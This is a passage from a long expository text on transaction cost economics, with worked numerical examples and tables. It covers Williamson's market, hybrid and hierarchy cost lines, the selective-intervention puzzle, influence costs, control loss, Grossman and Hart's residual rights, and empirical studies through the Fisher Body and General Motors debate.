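Some specific assets, such as houses, are hard to move. Williamson discussed a remote mining town in the days before cars, with one employer and harsh winters. A house that a miner built there would be worth very little to him if the mine laid him off, so he would want higher wages or a promise that the company would buy it back. Williamson argued that the company should own the houses and rent them out on long leases that bound the company but that tenants could easily end. Cars, mobile homes and mail-order catalogues later removed much of the problem by making assets less specific to the town, because workers could take their homes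 with them and shop elsewhere.

The mining town also exposes a weakness in the theory, which predicts that miners who foresaw how much the company could charge them for food would have insisted on protection, such as by running the store as a cooperative. Williamson doubted that any company store had ever been a cooperative, and attributed this to workers and their families being "irrepressible optimists" who rarely bargain over everything at the start. He still assumed foresight throughout the book, but conceded that this distorted his analysis of employment more than his analysis of commercial contracts.

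### Three cost lines

The cost model in Williamson's 1985 book compared only markets and firms. In a 1991 article, he added the hybrid and argued that each of the three adapts to disturbances in its own way and has its own kind of contract law. Governance costs rise with asset specificity, which he called k, in all three. The theory specifies only which arrangement starts cheapest and which rises fastest, so the costs used here are invented: 2 + 3k for the market, 4 + 1.5k for the hybrid and 8 + 0.5k for the firm.

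| Asset specificity (k) | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Market |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | Market |
| 4/3 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | Market or hybrid |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 | Hybrid |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 | Hybrid or hierarchy |
| 6 | 20 | 13 | 11 | Hierarchy |

The market is cheapest below k = 4/3, the hybrid between 4/3 and 4, and hierarchy above 4. Even the cheapest arrangement costs more as assets become more specific, rising from 2 at k = 0 to 11 at k = 6. Williamson pointed out that specificity is partly a design choice, so the company may do better to lower k by using a standard bracket and accepting a slightly worse bench.

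The starting costs of 2, 4 and 8 reflect incentives and administration. An independent supplier keeps every dollar it saves, which Williamson called high incentive intensity, so its customer has little need to supervise its spending. The head of a bracket department inside the furniture company keeps little or nothing of what the department saves, so the company must use budgets, audits and supervision, which Williamson called administrative control. When k is zero, the company gains nothing useful from these controls, because either side of a market deal could adapt by going elsewhere.

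The slopes of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 depend on how the parties adapt when something changes. Williamson combined two accounts of adaptation. The economist Friedrich Hayek had described people responding to price changes on their own, while Chester Barnard, an executive who wrote about management from experience, had described people inside organizations deliberately adjusting together. A workshop that makes ordinary screws can respond to a rise in the price of steel by raising its own price or finding other customers. But if a bracket has to fit the leg of one bench, nobody can change one without changing the other. Between independent firms, each such change needs a new agreement, and either side can hold out for a larger share of the gain. As k rises, the firms have more to lose by separating, so there is more to bargain over. Inside a firm, one manager can decide for both sides without negotiating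 a new agreement.

Contract law adds to the difference. Courts refuse to hear most disputes inside a firm, as Williamson had argued against Alchian and Demsetz, and he called this refusal "forbearance." The head of the bracket department can't threaten to sue the bench department, so the boss of both departments settles any quarrel over a change.

A hybrid falls between the two. The parties treat their contract as a framework, try to work out problems within it or through arbitration, and go to court only as a last resort. Changes in quantity are fairly easy to agree on. If the company asks for fewer brackets this month, the supplier has little reason to suspect a trick, since the company can't easily get them from anyone else. Price changes are harder, because one side gains what the other loses. Williamson therefore expected partners to allow price changes mainly where the reason is easy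 to check. A formula can pass on a rise in the market price of steel, but the supplier will probably have to absorb a rise in its own overheads.

Williamson argued that the features of markets and firms come in bundles, so a firm can't simply add a market's incentives to a boss's authority. He argued that a firm that tries to keep market incentives creates new problems, which is one reason firms don't grow without limit.

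The model can also help judge laws. If a law forbids the hybrid, the remaining two lines cross at k = 2.4. A transaction with k = 3 then moves into a firm at a cost of 9.5, although a hybrid would have cost 8.5. In the 1960s, the American government moved towards restricting one kind of hybrid, franchising, when it challenged the restrictions that the bicycle maker Schwinn placed on its franchised dealers. It was more lenient towards manufacturers that owned their distributors. Williamson, then working in the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more cautious because the restrictions might have been protecting the franchise system. The government won, but the Supreme Court effectively reversed the ruling a decade later.

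Printing arrangements in publishing resemble the three ranges. According to Klein and colleagues, newspapers generally own their presses because they need printing done immediately and nearby. Book publishers plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, so they generally buy their printing from others. Magazines fall between the two, using outside plants but likely signing long contracts with them. The example fits well, but it is weak evidence for the argument because the economists chose it as an illustration. They applied the same reasoning to General Motors' purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, which became a much more disputed case.

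The three lines leave out production costs. An outside supplier can often combine orders from many customers and produce a part more cheaply than a company that makes it only for itself. If making the bracket in-house added 1 to its production cost, hierarchy would not be cheapest until k = 5. Williamson expected this extra cost to shrink as parts became more unusual, because suppliers would have fewer similar orders to combine.

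The size of the investment may matter as well as its specificity. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2024) presents a formal model in which suppliers own the assets and compete in a spot market as long as sunk costs are low. When sunk costs are large, at most one supplier is active, and the best arrangement depends on how specific the asset is to the relationship. By this reasoning, the furniture company needn't worry much about a special bracket if the die for it costs very little.

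### Does assuming opportunism encourage it?

The sociologist Mark Granovetter objected in 1985 that economists wrote about business people as if they were strangers, when they often know one another or have friends and former colleagues in common. He argued that these ties do more to prevent cheating than contracts or hierarchies do, and that firms with strong ties have less reason to merge than Williamson's theory implies. He also thought that Williamson overestimated how well managers can settle conflicts by giving orders.

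Some evidence already suggested that business people rely less on contracts than economists supposed. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay reported preliminary findings that businessmen often failed to plan their exchanges completely and seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes. Planning and sanctions were often unnecessary and could do harm. But Macaulay also found that businessmen did use them when they thought the gains would outweigh the costs. Williamson could have accepted both findings.

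Williamson had made some room for personal ties. He cited Thomas Palay's studies of transport contracts, in which the negotiators' honour gave a deal extra protection, and he expected relationships with personal trust to survive more stress. In a 1993 article, however, he argued that what people call trust in business is mostly calculated risk, and that the word belongs to family and close friends. Even if he was right about the word, ties that make cheating less likely lower the cost of dealing with an outsider. If they reduce the hybrid's slope in the example from 1.5 to 1, the hybrid is cheapest from k = 1 to k = 8.

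The management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran made a different objection in 1996. They argued that a manager who expects employees to cheat will supervise them closely. Employees who notice this may feel less loyal and start cheating when nobody is looking, and the manager will take that as proof that they need more supervision. Managers who act on Williamson's theory could therefore help produce the opportunism it describes.

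Williamson replied the same year that people are better off being candid about opportunism, because they can then guard against it. He had made much the same argument about cooperatives in 1985. If a cooperative assumes that its members mean well, a few unscrupulous ones can exploit the rest, so anyone who wants it to succeed has to screen members and penalize cheating. He also opposed responding to opportunism by cheating first. He called Machiavelli's advice that a prince should break his word when keeping it would be against his interest "a very primitive response". A wiser prince, he thought, would give and ask for credible commitments, such as a payment that he forfeits if he breaks his word.

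This works better as a defence of safeguards between firms than of supervision inside them. A supplier is unlikely to take offence at a cancellation payment that protects its own investment, but an employee may well resent constant monitoring. Williamson draws his cost lines taking people's tendency to cheat as given. If supervision increases that tendency, hierarchy costs more than the lines suggest. Raising its starting cost from 8 to 10, for example, would move the switch from hybrid to hierarchy from k = 4 to k = 6. Neither side shows how large the effect is in real workplaces, and it probably depends on how managers supervise as well as how much.

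## Why is production not all carried out by one large firm?

Coase thought firms stop growing because each extra transaction costs more to organize than the last. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, found this unconvincing because the owner of a growing firm can always hire another manager. Williamson draws the firm's cost line starting above the market's because the firm has weaker incentives and more supervision, but this doesn't explain why a firm can't keep the market's incentives.

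Suppose the furniture company buys the workshop that makes its brackets. Grossman and Hart describe three steps that ought to make the purchase safe. The company keeps the former owner as the workshop's manager, continues to pay the old price for each bracket as a transfer price (the price one part of a firm charges another), and gives the manager all of the workshop's profit. The only change so far is that the company can give an order where the two sides would once have haggled for weeks.

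In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, Williamson (1988) called this selective intervention. Head office leaves the workshop alone as long as the market arrangement works, and steps in only when an order would bring a net gain. A firm that could do this would never do worse than the market and would sometimes do better. It could then buy its other suppliers on the same terms, and then their suppliers, until it ran the whole economy.

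Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter in Alt and Shepsle's edited volume, find much the same reasoning in a 1929 defence of socialism by Frederick Taylor, then president of the American Economic Association. Taylor argued that a socialist state could copy whatever capitalism did well, because it could give people money and let their purchases determine what its factories made.

Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, points out that the argument also works in reverse. Two independent firms could sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, so no merger should ever be worthwhile. Yet real firms make some things and buy others, as when a restaurant peels its own carrots or buys them ready peeled. Both arguments wrongly assume that people will behave the same way under a different owner because somebody has promised that they can.

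### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose the workshop's manager could reorganize the presses at a cost of $20,000, taken out of his profit, and save $50,000. As an independent owner, he would do it and gain $30,000. As an employee, he has to consider that head office may respond to the savings by cutting the transfer price or charging the workshop more for shared costs such as bookkeeping. If he expects to lose $40,000 of the savings this way, he would end up $10,000 worse off, so he leaves the presses alone.

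Williamson expected two other distortions if a firm tried to keep market incentives after a merger. The manager would neglect the machines, because he would receive the year's profit but no longer own them. Head office would also use its right to give orders to gain an advantage in bargaining.

The company could promise not to do any of this except for good cause. Williamson compared this promise to a variation on the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In the variation, Odysseus also tells the crew to loosen the ropes if the ship is in danger. When he shouts that there is danger, the crew can't tell whether he has seen a rock or merely wants to reach the Sirens, and he knows the sea better than they do. He could let a trusted officer decide, but then the ship would lose his judgement, and the officer might have interests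 of his own. A committee might be more trustworthy but too slow.

When head office says an intervention is necessary, the workshop's manager is in the same position as the crew. He can't ask a court to decide either, because courts leave most internal disputes to the firm. The company therefore usually gives up on copying the market. It accepts weaker incentives and pays for budgets and audits, because these limit the three distortions.

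The problem would partly remain even if the owner were kinder. Crémer finds that in all the main solutions to the puzzle, the owner can still act after the contract is signed and can't commit not to. In one of his own models, a supplier works hard partly to prove its ability. A distant customer sees only whether the results are good, and drops the supplier if they are not. An owner with better information may recognize an able manager who had a bad year and keep him on. That is sensible and humane, but a manager who expects it has less reason to work hard.

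The blog post *More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, where interventions from above made it hard to sustain an experiment with a very flat, decentralized organization. It also suggests that steep hierarchies, unions and managers' concern for their reputations can make it harder for people at the top to interfere.

### Lobbying the boss

Milgrom and Roberts argue that central authority distinguishes a firm, and that "the authority to intervene inevitably implies the authority to intervene inefficiently". The person in charge may interfere without good reason. Others in the firm may also lobby that person for decisions that suit them. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time spent lobbying, the bad decisions made when it succeeds, and whatever the firm gives up in trying to prevent it.

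Suppose the furniture company can afford one new machine a year. The machine would be worth $100,000 to one department and $80,000 to the other, and each year the bench and table departments are equally likely to be the one that would gain more. A boss who studies the case can always choose correctly. But because the department heads know the boss can be persuaded, each spends $15,000 worth of working time on presentations and flattering forecasts, which leaves the company with $70,000. If the departments took turns, the machine would go to the wrong one half the time and be worth $90,000 on average, but neither would have a reason to lobby. Taking turns is better whenever lobbying would cost more than $10,000 in total.

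The boss may promise to ignore lobbying, but will still want to listen when a department head knows something important, such as that a press is about to fail. Once people expect the boss to listen, they will keep making such claims. Milgrom and Roberts argued in 1988 that this can make rigid rules a firm's best choice, even when the rules look wasteful. Powell (2013) extends the argument to the size of the firm in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*. If the company sells the table department, its boss no longer decides which machines that department gets, so the department head has no reason to lobby the boss for them. Lobbying won't stop altogether, since suppliers also try to influence their customers, but there will be fewer decisions to lobby over.

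### Orders that pass through many hands

Firms would still lose something as they grew even if everyone in them wanted the same thing. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and pictures in a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last version was recognizably a cat. Williamson thought that orders change in a similar way as they pass down a hierarchy, as do reports on their way up. The head of a larger firm also has more to keep track of, and so must know less about each part.

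van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model. It uses α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, which is always less than 1. The span of control, s, is the number of subordinates each manager can direct, and n is the number of levels, counting the head of the firm and the production workers. An order therefore passes through n − 1 handoffs, and the fraction that survives is α multiplied by itself that many times, or αⁿ⁻¹. If each handoff preserves 90 percent, two preserve 81 percent and five only 59 percent.

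A firm with n levels has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers, who together do as much useful work as (αs)ⁿ⁻¹ workers who carried out the top manager's intentions perfectly. If one such worker makes one unit of output, the firm's net revenue is approximately

(P − r)(αs)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀sⁿ/(s − β)

where P is the price of a unit, r is its cost apart from wages, w₀ is a production worker's wage, and β is how many times more each level earns than the level below. The last term is the wage bill, including managers.

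The table uses invented figures: a span of five, an α of 0.9, a margin of $250 per unit before wages, a production wage of $100 a day, and 50 percent more pay at each higher level.

| Handoffs | Production workers | Intent that survives | Equivalent in perfectly directed workers | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | $475 |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | 20 | $1,588 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | 91 | $5,069 |
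| 4 | 625 | 66% | 410 | $13,447 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | 1,845 | $15,217 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | 8,304 | −$155,713 |

The firm should stop at five handoffs, because a sixth would turn its profit into a large loss. But if α were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the best number of handoffs would be ten, and the firm would have nearly ten million production workers. In this model, any loss in transmission limits the firm's size, but a modest improvement in transmission can raise that limit beyond the size of any real company. A flatter hierarchy has fewer handoffs, but each manager then has less time for each subordinate, so more may be lost at each handoff.

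Economists have disputed whether the losses compound. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that they need not if monitoring is effective, so a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That seems hasty, because people can question an order as well as pass it on. A press operator who is told to drill through a hinge will probably ask whether somebody has made a mistake. The head of the firm can also send everyone the same written instruction, bypassing the layers of management.

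Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a badly informed boss asks the wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and becomes even worse informed. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of the ten runs they report. But it didn't collapse in an earlier version, where answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, and did so only when they assumed that answers get worse faster than questions do. The experiments they cite give some support for that assumption but don't establish that collapse is inevitable.

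Grossman and Hart raise a more basic objection, that models of this kind apply equally well to a chain of outside contractors. If the furniture company instructs an agency, which instructs a subcontractor, the message still passes through two handoffs. Although control loss can explain why long chains of command work badly, it can't by itself explain why a chain should lie inside one firm. It is a reason to use the market only where a price or a standard specification can replace detailed orders, as when the company buys ordinary screws from a catalogue.

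### Who decides when the contract is silent?

Grossman and Hart wanted to explain both the gains and the losses from a merger by a single cause. They built on the point in Hart's reply to Alchian and Demsetz that an asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. They called this power residual rights of control. For example, if a publisher has ordered a certain number of books and then wants a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

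Their other example is a power plant next to a coal mine. Coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows in advance which one will cause problems in the boiler. If it turns out to be ash, a power company that owns the mine can order coal from a cleaner seam. If the mining company owns the power plant, it can order changes to the boiler instead. A contract could give the power company a say over which seam to dig, but listing every such right would cost far more than transferring ownership. This theory assumes that contracts have to be incomplete.

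The model has two dates. At the first, the parties agree on who will own what, and then each makes an investment that a court couldn't verify, such as a manager's effort in setting up a well-run plant. At the second, they learn what needs doing and negotiate. They know the same facts and negotiation costs nothing, so they always agree on the best course of action. Each gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half the gain from agreeing.

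Suppose the furniture company's manager can spend $60,000 preparing a new line of benches that will be worth $100,000, and the workshop's manager can spend $80,000 on a better process that will be worth $140,000. Both investments pay off in full if the two agree at the second date. If they don't, whoever owns the workshop can still use it to get part of the value of their own investment, and the other gets nothing. That part is $80,000 if the company owns the workshop and $100,000 if the workshop's manager does.

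If the company owns the workshop, it invests 60 because it gets back 90, the 80 it could get alone plus half of the remaining 20. The workshop's manager doesn't invest, because he would spend 80 and get only 70, half of 140. If the manager owns the workshop, he invests because he gets back 120, but the company doesn't, because it would spend 60 and get only 50.

| Owner of the workshop | Company's return on 60 | Workshop manager's return on 80 | Who invests | Joint net gain |
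|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 90 | 70 | Company | 40 |
| Workshop's manager | 50 | 120 | Workshop's manager | 60 |

Both investments together would produce a net gain of 100, but neither form of ownership achieves it. Here the firms should stay separate, because the workshop manager's investment matters more. If the new process were worth only 110, its net gain would be 30 and the company should buy the workshop. In general, control should go to the party whose investment depends on it most. The talks never fail, but the possibility of failure drives these results because each side considers, before investing, how strong its position would be without an agreement.

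Oliver Hart and John Moore later extended the approach to more than two people and more than one asset. The theory also defines a merger in an unusual way. In insurance, for example, Grossman and Hart put less weight on whether a sales agent is called an employee than on who owns the list of clients. Michael Riordan disagreed with this definition, as Crémer recounts, because he thought a firm's boundary depended on who runs its internal management controls. If the furniture company owns the bracket die and leases it to an independent workshop, Grossman and Hart would call this integration, but Riordan would not.

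### Haggling afterwards or investing badly beforehand

In Grossman and Hart's model, renegotiation is free, so all the waste comes from choosing the wrong level of investment beforehand. In the workshop example one manager invests too little, but a manager who controls both firms may invest too much, because his investment would return even more if the talks failed and he could run everything his own way. For Williamson, the main loss came from haggling and slow adaptation after the contract was signed. He argued that a merger would reduce both but would also weaken incentives and add bureaucracy. Grossman and Hart assume that managers' incentives stay equally strong after a merger and that an owner can't audit a subsidiary any better than a customer could audit a separate supplier.

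The two theories therefore disagree about whether it matters who buys whom. Grossman and Hart thought it mattered a great deal, because the buyer gains control and the seller loses it. Williamson thought it mattered little, because managers on both sides would have weaker incentives after the merger either way. He wrote that mergers in manufacturing appeared to fit his account better, but he didn't treat this as decisive.

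Milgrom and Roberts show that, in either theory, hold-up causes waste only if something prevents an upfront payment from solving the problem. In the earlier example of the bracket, a supplier who expected the company to force the price down to 50 would lose 70 on the die. If the company pays 70 towards the die at the start, the supplier breaks even and builds it. The threat of hold-up then affects who gets the money, but not what they produce. In Grossman and Hart's model, such a payment fails because nobody can write an enforceable contract for the investment itself. Milgrom and Roberts put more weight on the cost of bargaining, which brings them closer to Williamson. They also object that a theory built on physical assets explains little about law firms or software companies, whose main assets are the working relationships among their staff.

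*Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) uses bargaining to explain the costs of both independence and ownership. If the workshop is independent, talks may fail even when the company's plan for it is better. Owning the workshop lets the company impose its plan, but the company and the workshop manager may still fail to agree when the manager's plan is better. The company should therefore own the workshop if the company's plans are likely to be more profitable than the manager's. In this model, even a manager inside a firm has to bargain with the boss, which seems realistic.

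### Attention, motives and control

Control loss comes from the limits of human attention and communication. It would occur even among people with identical aims, and it shrinks as each handoff becomes more accurate. People neglect machines and lobby the boss, by contrast, when they care more about their own pay or department than about the firm. Lobbying also depends on the boss having discretion, so a rule that limits this discretion can reduce lobbying without changing what anybody wants.

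The unenforceable promise and the distorted investments both arise from divided control. Someone has to make the final decisions about the workshop where the contract is silent, and two people with separate interests can't both do so. Motives matter too, since two managers who cared only about their joint profit would both invest the right amount. But the problem can arise even if nobody is lazy, dishonest or badly informed. In Grossman and Hart's model, the managers know the same facts and bargain without cost, yet they may still invest too little or too much. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. Their claim is therefore more plausible for limits of attention and motive than for limits caused by divided control.

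## How well do the theory's predictions fit real firms?

Williamson's theory predicts that a company is more likely to make a part itself, or to sign a long contract with its supplier, when the part needs a more specific investment, when the part is more complex, or when specific assets are at stake and the future is hard to predict. Researchers can test this by scoring a few hundred parts or contracts on these attributes and checking whether the scores predict what the companies did.

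### The cost nobody observes

Comparing the costs themselves would be more direct, but a company that makes its own brackets never finds out what it would have cost to arrange to buy them. Companies also don't choose at random. In the earlier example of the three cost lines, leaving hybrids aside, a fairly standard bracket (k = 1) costs 5 to govern through the market and 8.5 inside the firm. A very specialized one (k = 6) costs 20 through the market and 11 inside. A sensible company buys the first and makes the second. A researcher who sees that it spent 5 on governing the purchase and 11 on governing production may conclude that making costs 6 more, when making the specialized bracket actually saved 9. Economists call this error selection bias.

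Most studies therefore try to explain the choice instead of the cost, by estimating how much each attribute changes the probability that the company makes the part. This works without the missing cost as long as companies usually pick the cheaper arrangement, but it reveals only the difference between the two costs. If companies tend to make specialized parts themselves, it may be because such parts are unusually expensive to buy or unusually cheap to organize in-house.

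Specificity is also partly a choice. A company that already plans to make its own brackets can safely design an unusual one, so integration may lead to specificity as well as result from it. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a review of the economic evidence, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) call this kind of problem "ubiquitous" and note that researchers rarely have a good remedy. In one of their examples, an oil company that takes over a petrol station from an independent dealer often switches it from full service to self-service at the same time, so it is hard to tell which decision led to the other.

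When a law forces companies into an arrangement they would have rejected, researchers can observe the results. Some local authorities have required companies to separate from their retail outlets, often to protect independent dealers. Lafontaine and Slade find that such rules typically lead to higher prices and worse service. The companies apparently had good reasons to integrate, but hold-up need not have been one of them. Even without any risk of hold-up, integration lowers prices because the company avoids adding one monopoly profit margin on top of another.

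### Car parts, aircraft parts, coal and ships

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied 133 components used by General Motors and Ford. They thought the most important specific asset was know-how. A supplier that develops a new part learns things that it can't easily pass on to anyone else, so the car maker may find it hard to switch suppliers. They found that the car makers were more likely to make a part themselves if it had taken more engineering effort to design or if only one car maker used it.

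Scott Masten's 1984 study of an aerospace company's parts found the same pattern. Lafontaine and Slade report that the company was more likely to make a part itself if the part was highly specialized or if the company classed it as complex. Needing the supplier nearby had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Masten was also one of the few researchers to test whether specificity and complexity matter more in combination, as Williamson's argument requires, and found that they do.

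A coal-fired power station built at the mouth of a mine depends more on its supplier than one with several mines and a railway within reach. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) compared 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities and found that the two sides signed longer contracts when their investments were more specific to each other. Contracts were longer for power stations at the mouth of a mine, and in regions where less coal was traded in one-off sales.

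Later work on coal mostly supports the theory. *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) found longer contracts where mines had made specific investments in reserves and where utilities had built generating units for a particular coal. But contracts were shorter where capacity was dedicated to one buyer, although the theory predicts longer ones.

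*Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker 2016) deals more directly with the problem that companies choose their own investments. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 changed what some American utilities needed from their coal suppliers, and Kacker compared contract changes at the affected utilities with those elsewhere over the same years. This makes it less likely that the contracts caused the investments, so the study gives better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of long and short contracts. The results broadly supported the theory's prediction about what happens when specificity falls. Coal contracts had been getting shorter in general, from an average of about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s (figures cited by Kosnik and Lange 2009), but many things changed in the coal business over that time.

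Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder studied naval shipbuilding at one yard in *The Costs of Organization* (1991). One late component can stop work on a whole ship, and the yard was more likely to do a job itself when timing mattered more or when the job needed specialized skills. It was also more likely to keep jobs that needed specialized equipment, but that result could have been due to chance. The yard was more likely to keep its simplest and most complex jobs than those in between.

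The study also tried to estimate the costs of organization. For jobs done inside the yard, it measured these costs by the time managers spent planning and supervising each job. It then combined these figures with the yard's choices to infer what subcontracting would have cost. Specialized skills favoured doing the work inside mainly because they made it cheaper to organize there, and they did not seem to make subcontracting much more hazardous. A study of the choices alone would have counted the preference for inside work as support for Williamson's account of hold-up, but it fits Coase's emphasis on the ordinary costs of direction at least as well.

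### Why the reviews disagree

Lafontaine and Slade sorted results by the kind of specificity each study measured. A result is statistically significant here if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| What is specific | Results | Points to more integration | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
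| Equipment | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Skills and knowledge | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Capacity dedicated to one customer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Not divided by kind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

They concluded that "the weight of the evidence is overwhelming". David and Han (2004), in *A systematic assessment of the empirical support for transaction cost economics*, found much weaker support. Of the 308 statistical tests they examined from 63 articles, a little under half gave the theory significant support. The evidence was stronger for asset specificity than for uncertainty or performance.

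The reviews disagree partly because they count results differently. Lafontaine and Slade mainly looked for statistically significant results that contradicted the theory, and found very few. David and Han treated a result that could be due to chance as a failure to support it. By that standard, 18 of the 25 results in the table support the theory, which is good but not overwhelming. This stricter method can mislead, because five studies that each narrowly miss significance in the same direction would count as five failures, though together they are fairly strong evidence.

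*Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006) combined 557 correlations from 200 studies and corrected them for sampling and measurement errors. The average correlation between asset specificity and hierarchy was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose half of a company's parts are specialized and it makes half of all its parts. A correlation of 0.16 then means that it makes 58 percent of the specialized parts and 42 percent of the others. Someone who guessed whether the company made a part only from whether the part was specialized would be wrong 42 percent of the time.

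The effect also varied a lot between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.16, as large as the average. If the true effects followed a normal distribution, more specific assets would go with less integration in about one setting in six. Specificity had a stronger correlation, 0.28, with what Geyskens and colleagues call relational governance, meaning close partnerships that rely largely on informal understandings. However, researchers usually measure such partnerships by managers' own answers to questionnaires, and the same person may be describing both the investment and the relationship.

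Different kinds of uncertainty also had different effects. Companies were somewhat more likely to choose hierarchy when they couldn't predict how much they would need, or when they found it hard to check a supplier's performance. They were less likely to choose it when technology was changing unpredictably, presumably because they wanted to be free to switch suppliers. A review that treats these as one variable will find weak results because the effects partly cancel. Taken together, the three kinds of uncertainty had a larger effect than asset specificity, which fits poorly with Williamson's description of specificity as the theory's locomotive.

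Geyskens and colleagues also questioned whether the hazards work in combination, which is the central step in Williamson's argument. Surprisingly few studies, only 21, reported testing this, and 10 found a significant effect. Because that was no more than half, Geyskens and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the idea. But if combinations made no difference, chance would produce only about one significant result in 21 tests. Producing ten by chance would take around 200 tests, with most of the failures left unpublished. Some failures probably did go unpublished, as Geyskens and colleagues point out, but the published results favour Williamson more than their verdict suggests.

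Geyskens and colleagues found that hierarchy had a small positive effect on performance and relational governance a larger one, even after they allowed for the fact that companies choose their arrangements. They took this as strong support for the advice that follows from the theory. But an average effect tests the theory only indirectly, because the theory implies that hierarchy is better for some transactions and worse for others.

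In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2008), Macher and Richman surveyed a wider range of subjects, including law, political science and health. They found considerable support for many of the theory's central claims, along with unresolved problems in theory and measurement. Outside business research, scholars had mostly applied the theory piecemeal.

The measurement problems are serious. Christopher Woodruff's 2002 study of shoe manufacturers found that they were less likely to own shops when fashions changed often. This is the one significant negative result in Lafontaine and Slade's table, which treats frequent fashion change as a measure of specialized knowledge. Lafontaine and Slade also list it as a measure of risk and of how much the shopkeeper's effort matters. Transaction cost theory predicts more integration if fashion change measures specialized knowledge, while a standard theory of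 incentives predicts less if it measures the importance of the shopkeeper's effort. Someone who chooses the interpretation after seeing the result can therefore make either theory look right.

Some of the evidence fits Grossman and Hart's theory better than Williamson's. Grossman and Hart argue that control should go to the party whose investment matters more, so knowing that an investment is specific is not enough. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2005 that British manufacturing plants were more likely to integrate with a supplier when the buyer's industry did a lot of research, but less likely when the supplier's did. Similarly, studies of franchising find that chains tend to leave an outlet to an independent owner when the local operator's effort matters most, and to run more outlets themselves when the brand matters more. Williamson's theory has done best with manufacturers and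 their suppliers, where most researchers have tested it.

### Fisher Body and General Motors

For a long time, the best-known example of hold-up was the case that Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described in 1978. In 1919, General Motors bought 60 percent of Fisher Body and agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. According to *Contracting on time*, the contract also gave the Fisher brothers a share of the profits and half the voting rights for five years. The four younger brothers had guaranteed jobs for five years, and the two eldest had seven-year contracts that they could leave after five.

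In Klein's account, the ten-year agreement protected Fisher, because its specialized equipment would have lost much of its value if General Motors had bought bodies elsewhere. But the agreement also kept General Motors from switching suppliers if Fisher raised its prices, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Buyers then switched from open cars to closed ones much faster than expected, and General Motors needed far more bodies.

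The price formula left out the cost of capital, which gave Fisher a reason to use labour where machines would have been cheaper. If Fisher bought a press that cut the labour cost of a body by $20, it would lose $3.52 of margin per body and also have to pay for the press. Klein argued that Fisher took advantage of this and refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors ended the problem by buying the rest of the company in 1926.

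In 2000, the *Journal of Law and Economics* published several articles that checked this story against company records and court testimony. Coase's *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* found that Fisher had put most of its new plants near those of General Motors. The Fisher brothers were also part of General Motors' management before 1926, which makes it harder to see them as outsiders exploiting a customer. *The Fable of Fisher Body*, by Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, described a relationship based on trust and argued that General Motors wanted to coordinate body making and car assembly more closely.

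Robert Freeland reversed this account in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*. He argued that General Motors bought Fisher largely to keep the brothers, who had knowledge it needed and could still leave after a merger, and that the merger left them in a stronger position to make demands.

Klein replied in the same issue and again in 2007 with a narrower claim. He argued that the contract worked well at first and that the hold-up came around 1925, when demand had grown beyond what the contract was written to handle and Fisher was reluctant to pay for a new plant that General Motors wanted in Flint, Michigan. More broadly, he argued that a long-term contract meant to prevent one kind of hold-up can create another when conditions change.

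Coase and the other critics seem to be right about the original story, particularly about where the plants were. Klein's narrower claim about 1925 is harder to settle, because a company may hesitate over a large investment either to get better terms or because it isn't sure the investment will be profitable, and the records can look much the same. Coase also pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames for General Motors with expensive specialized equipment and remained independent for decades. So even if Klein was right about 1925, specific assets did not make a merger inevitable.

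### Plants that ship nothing to their owners

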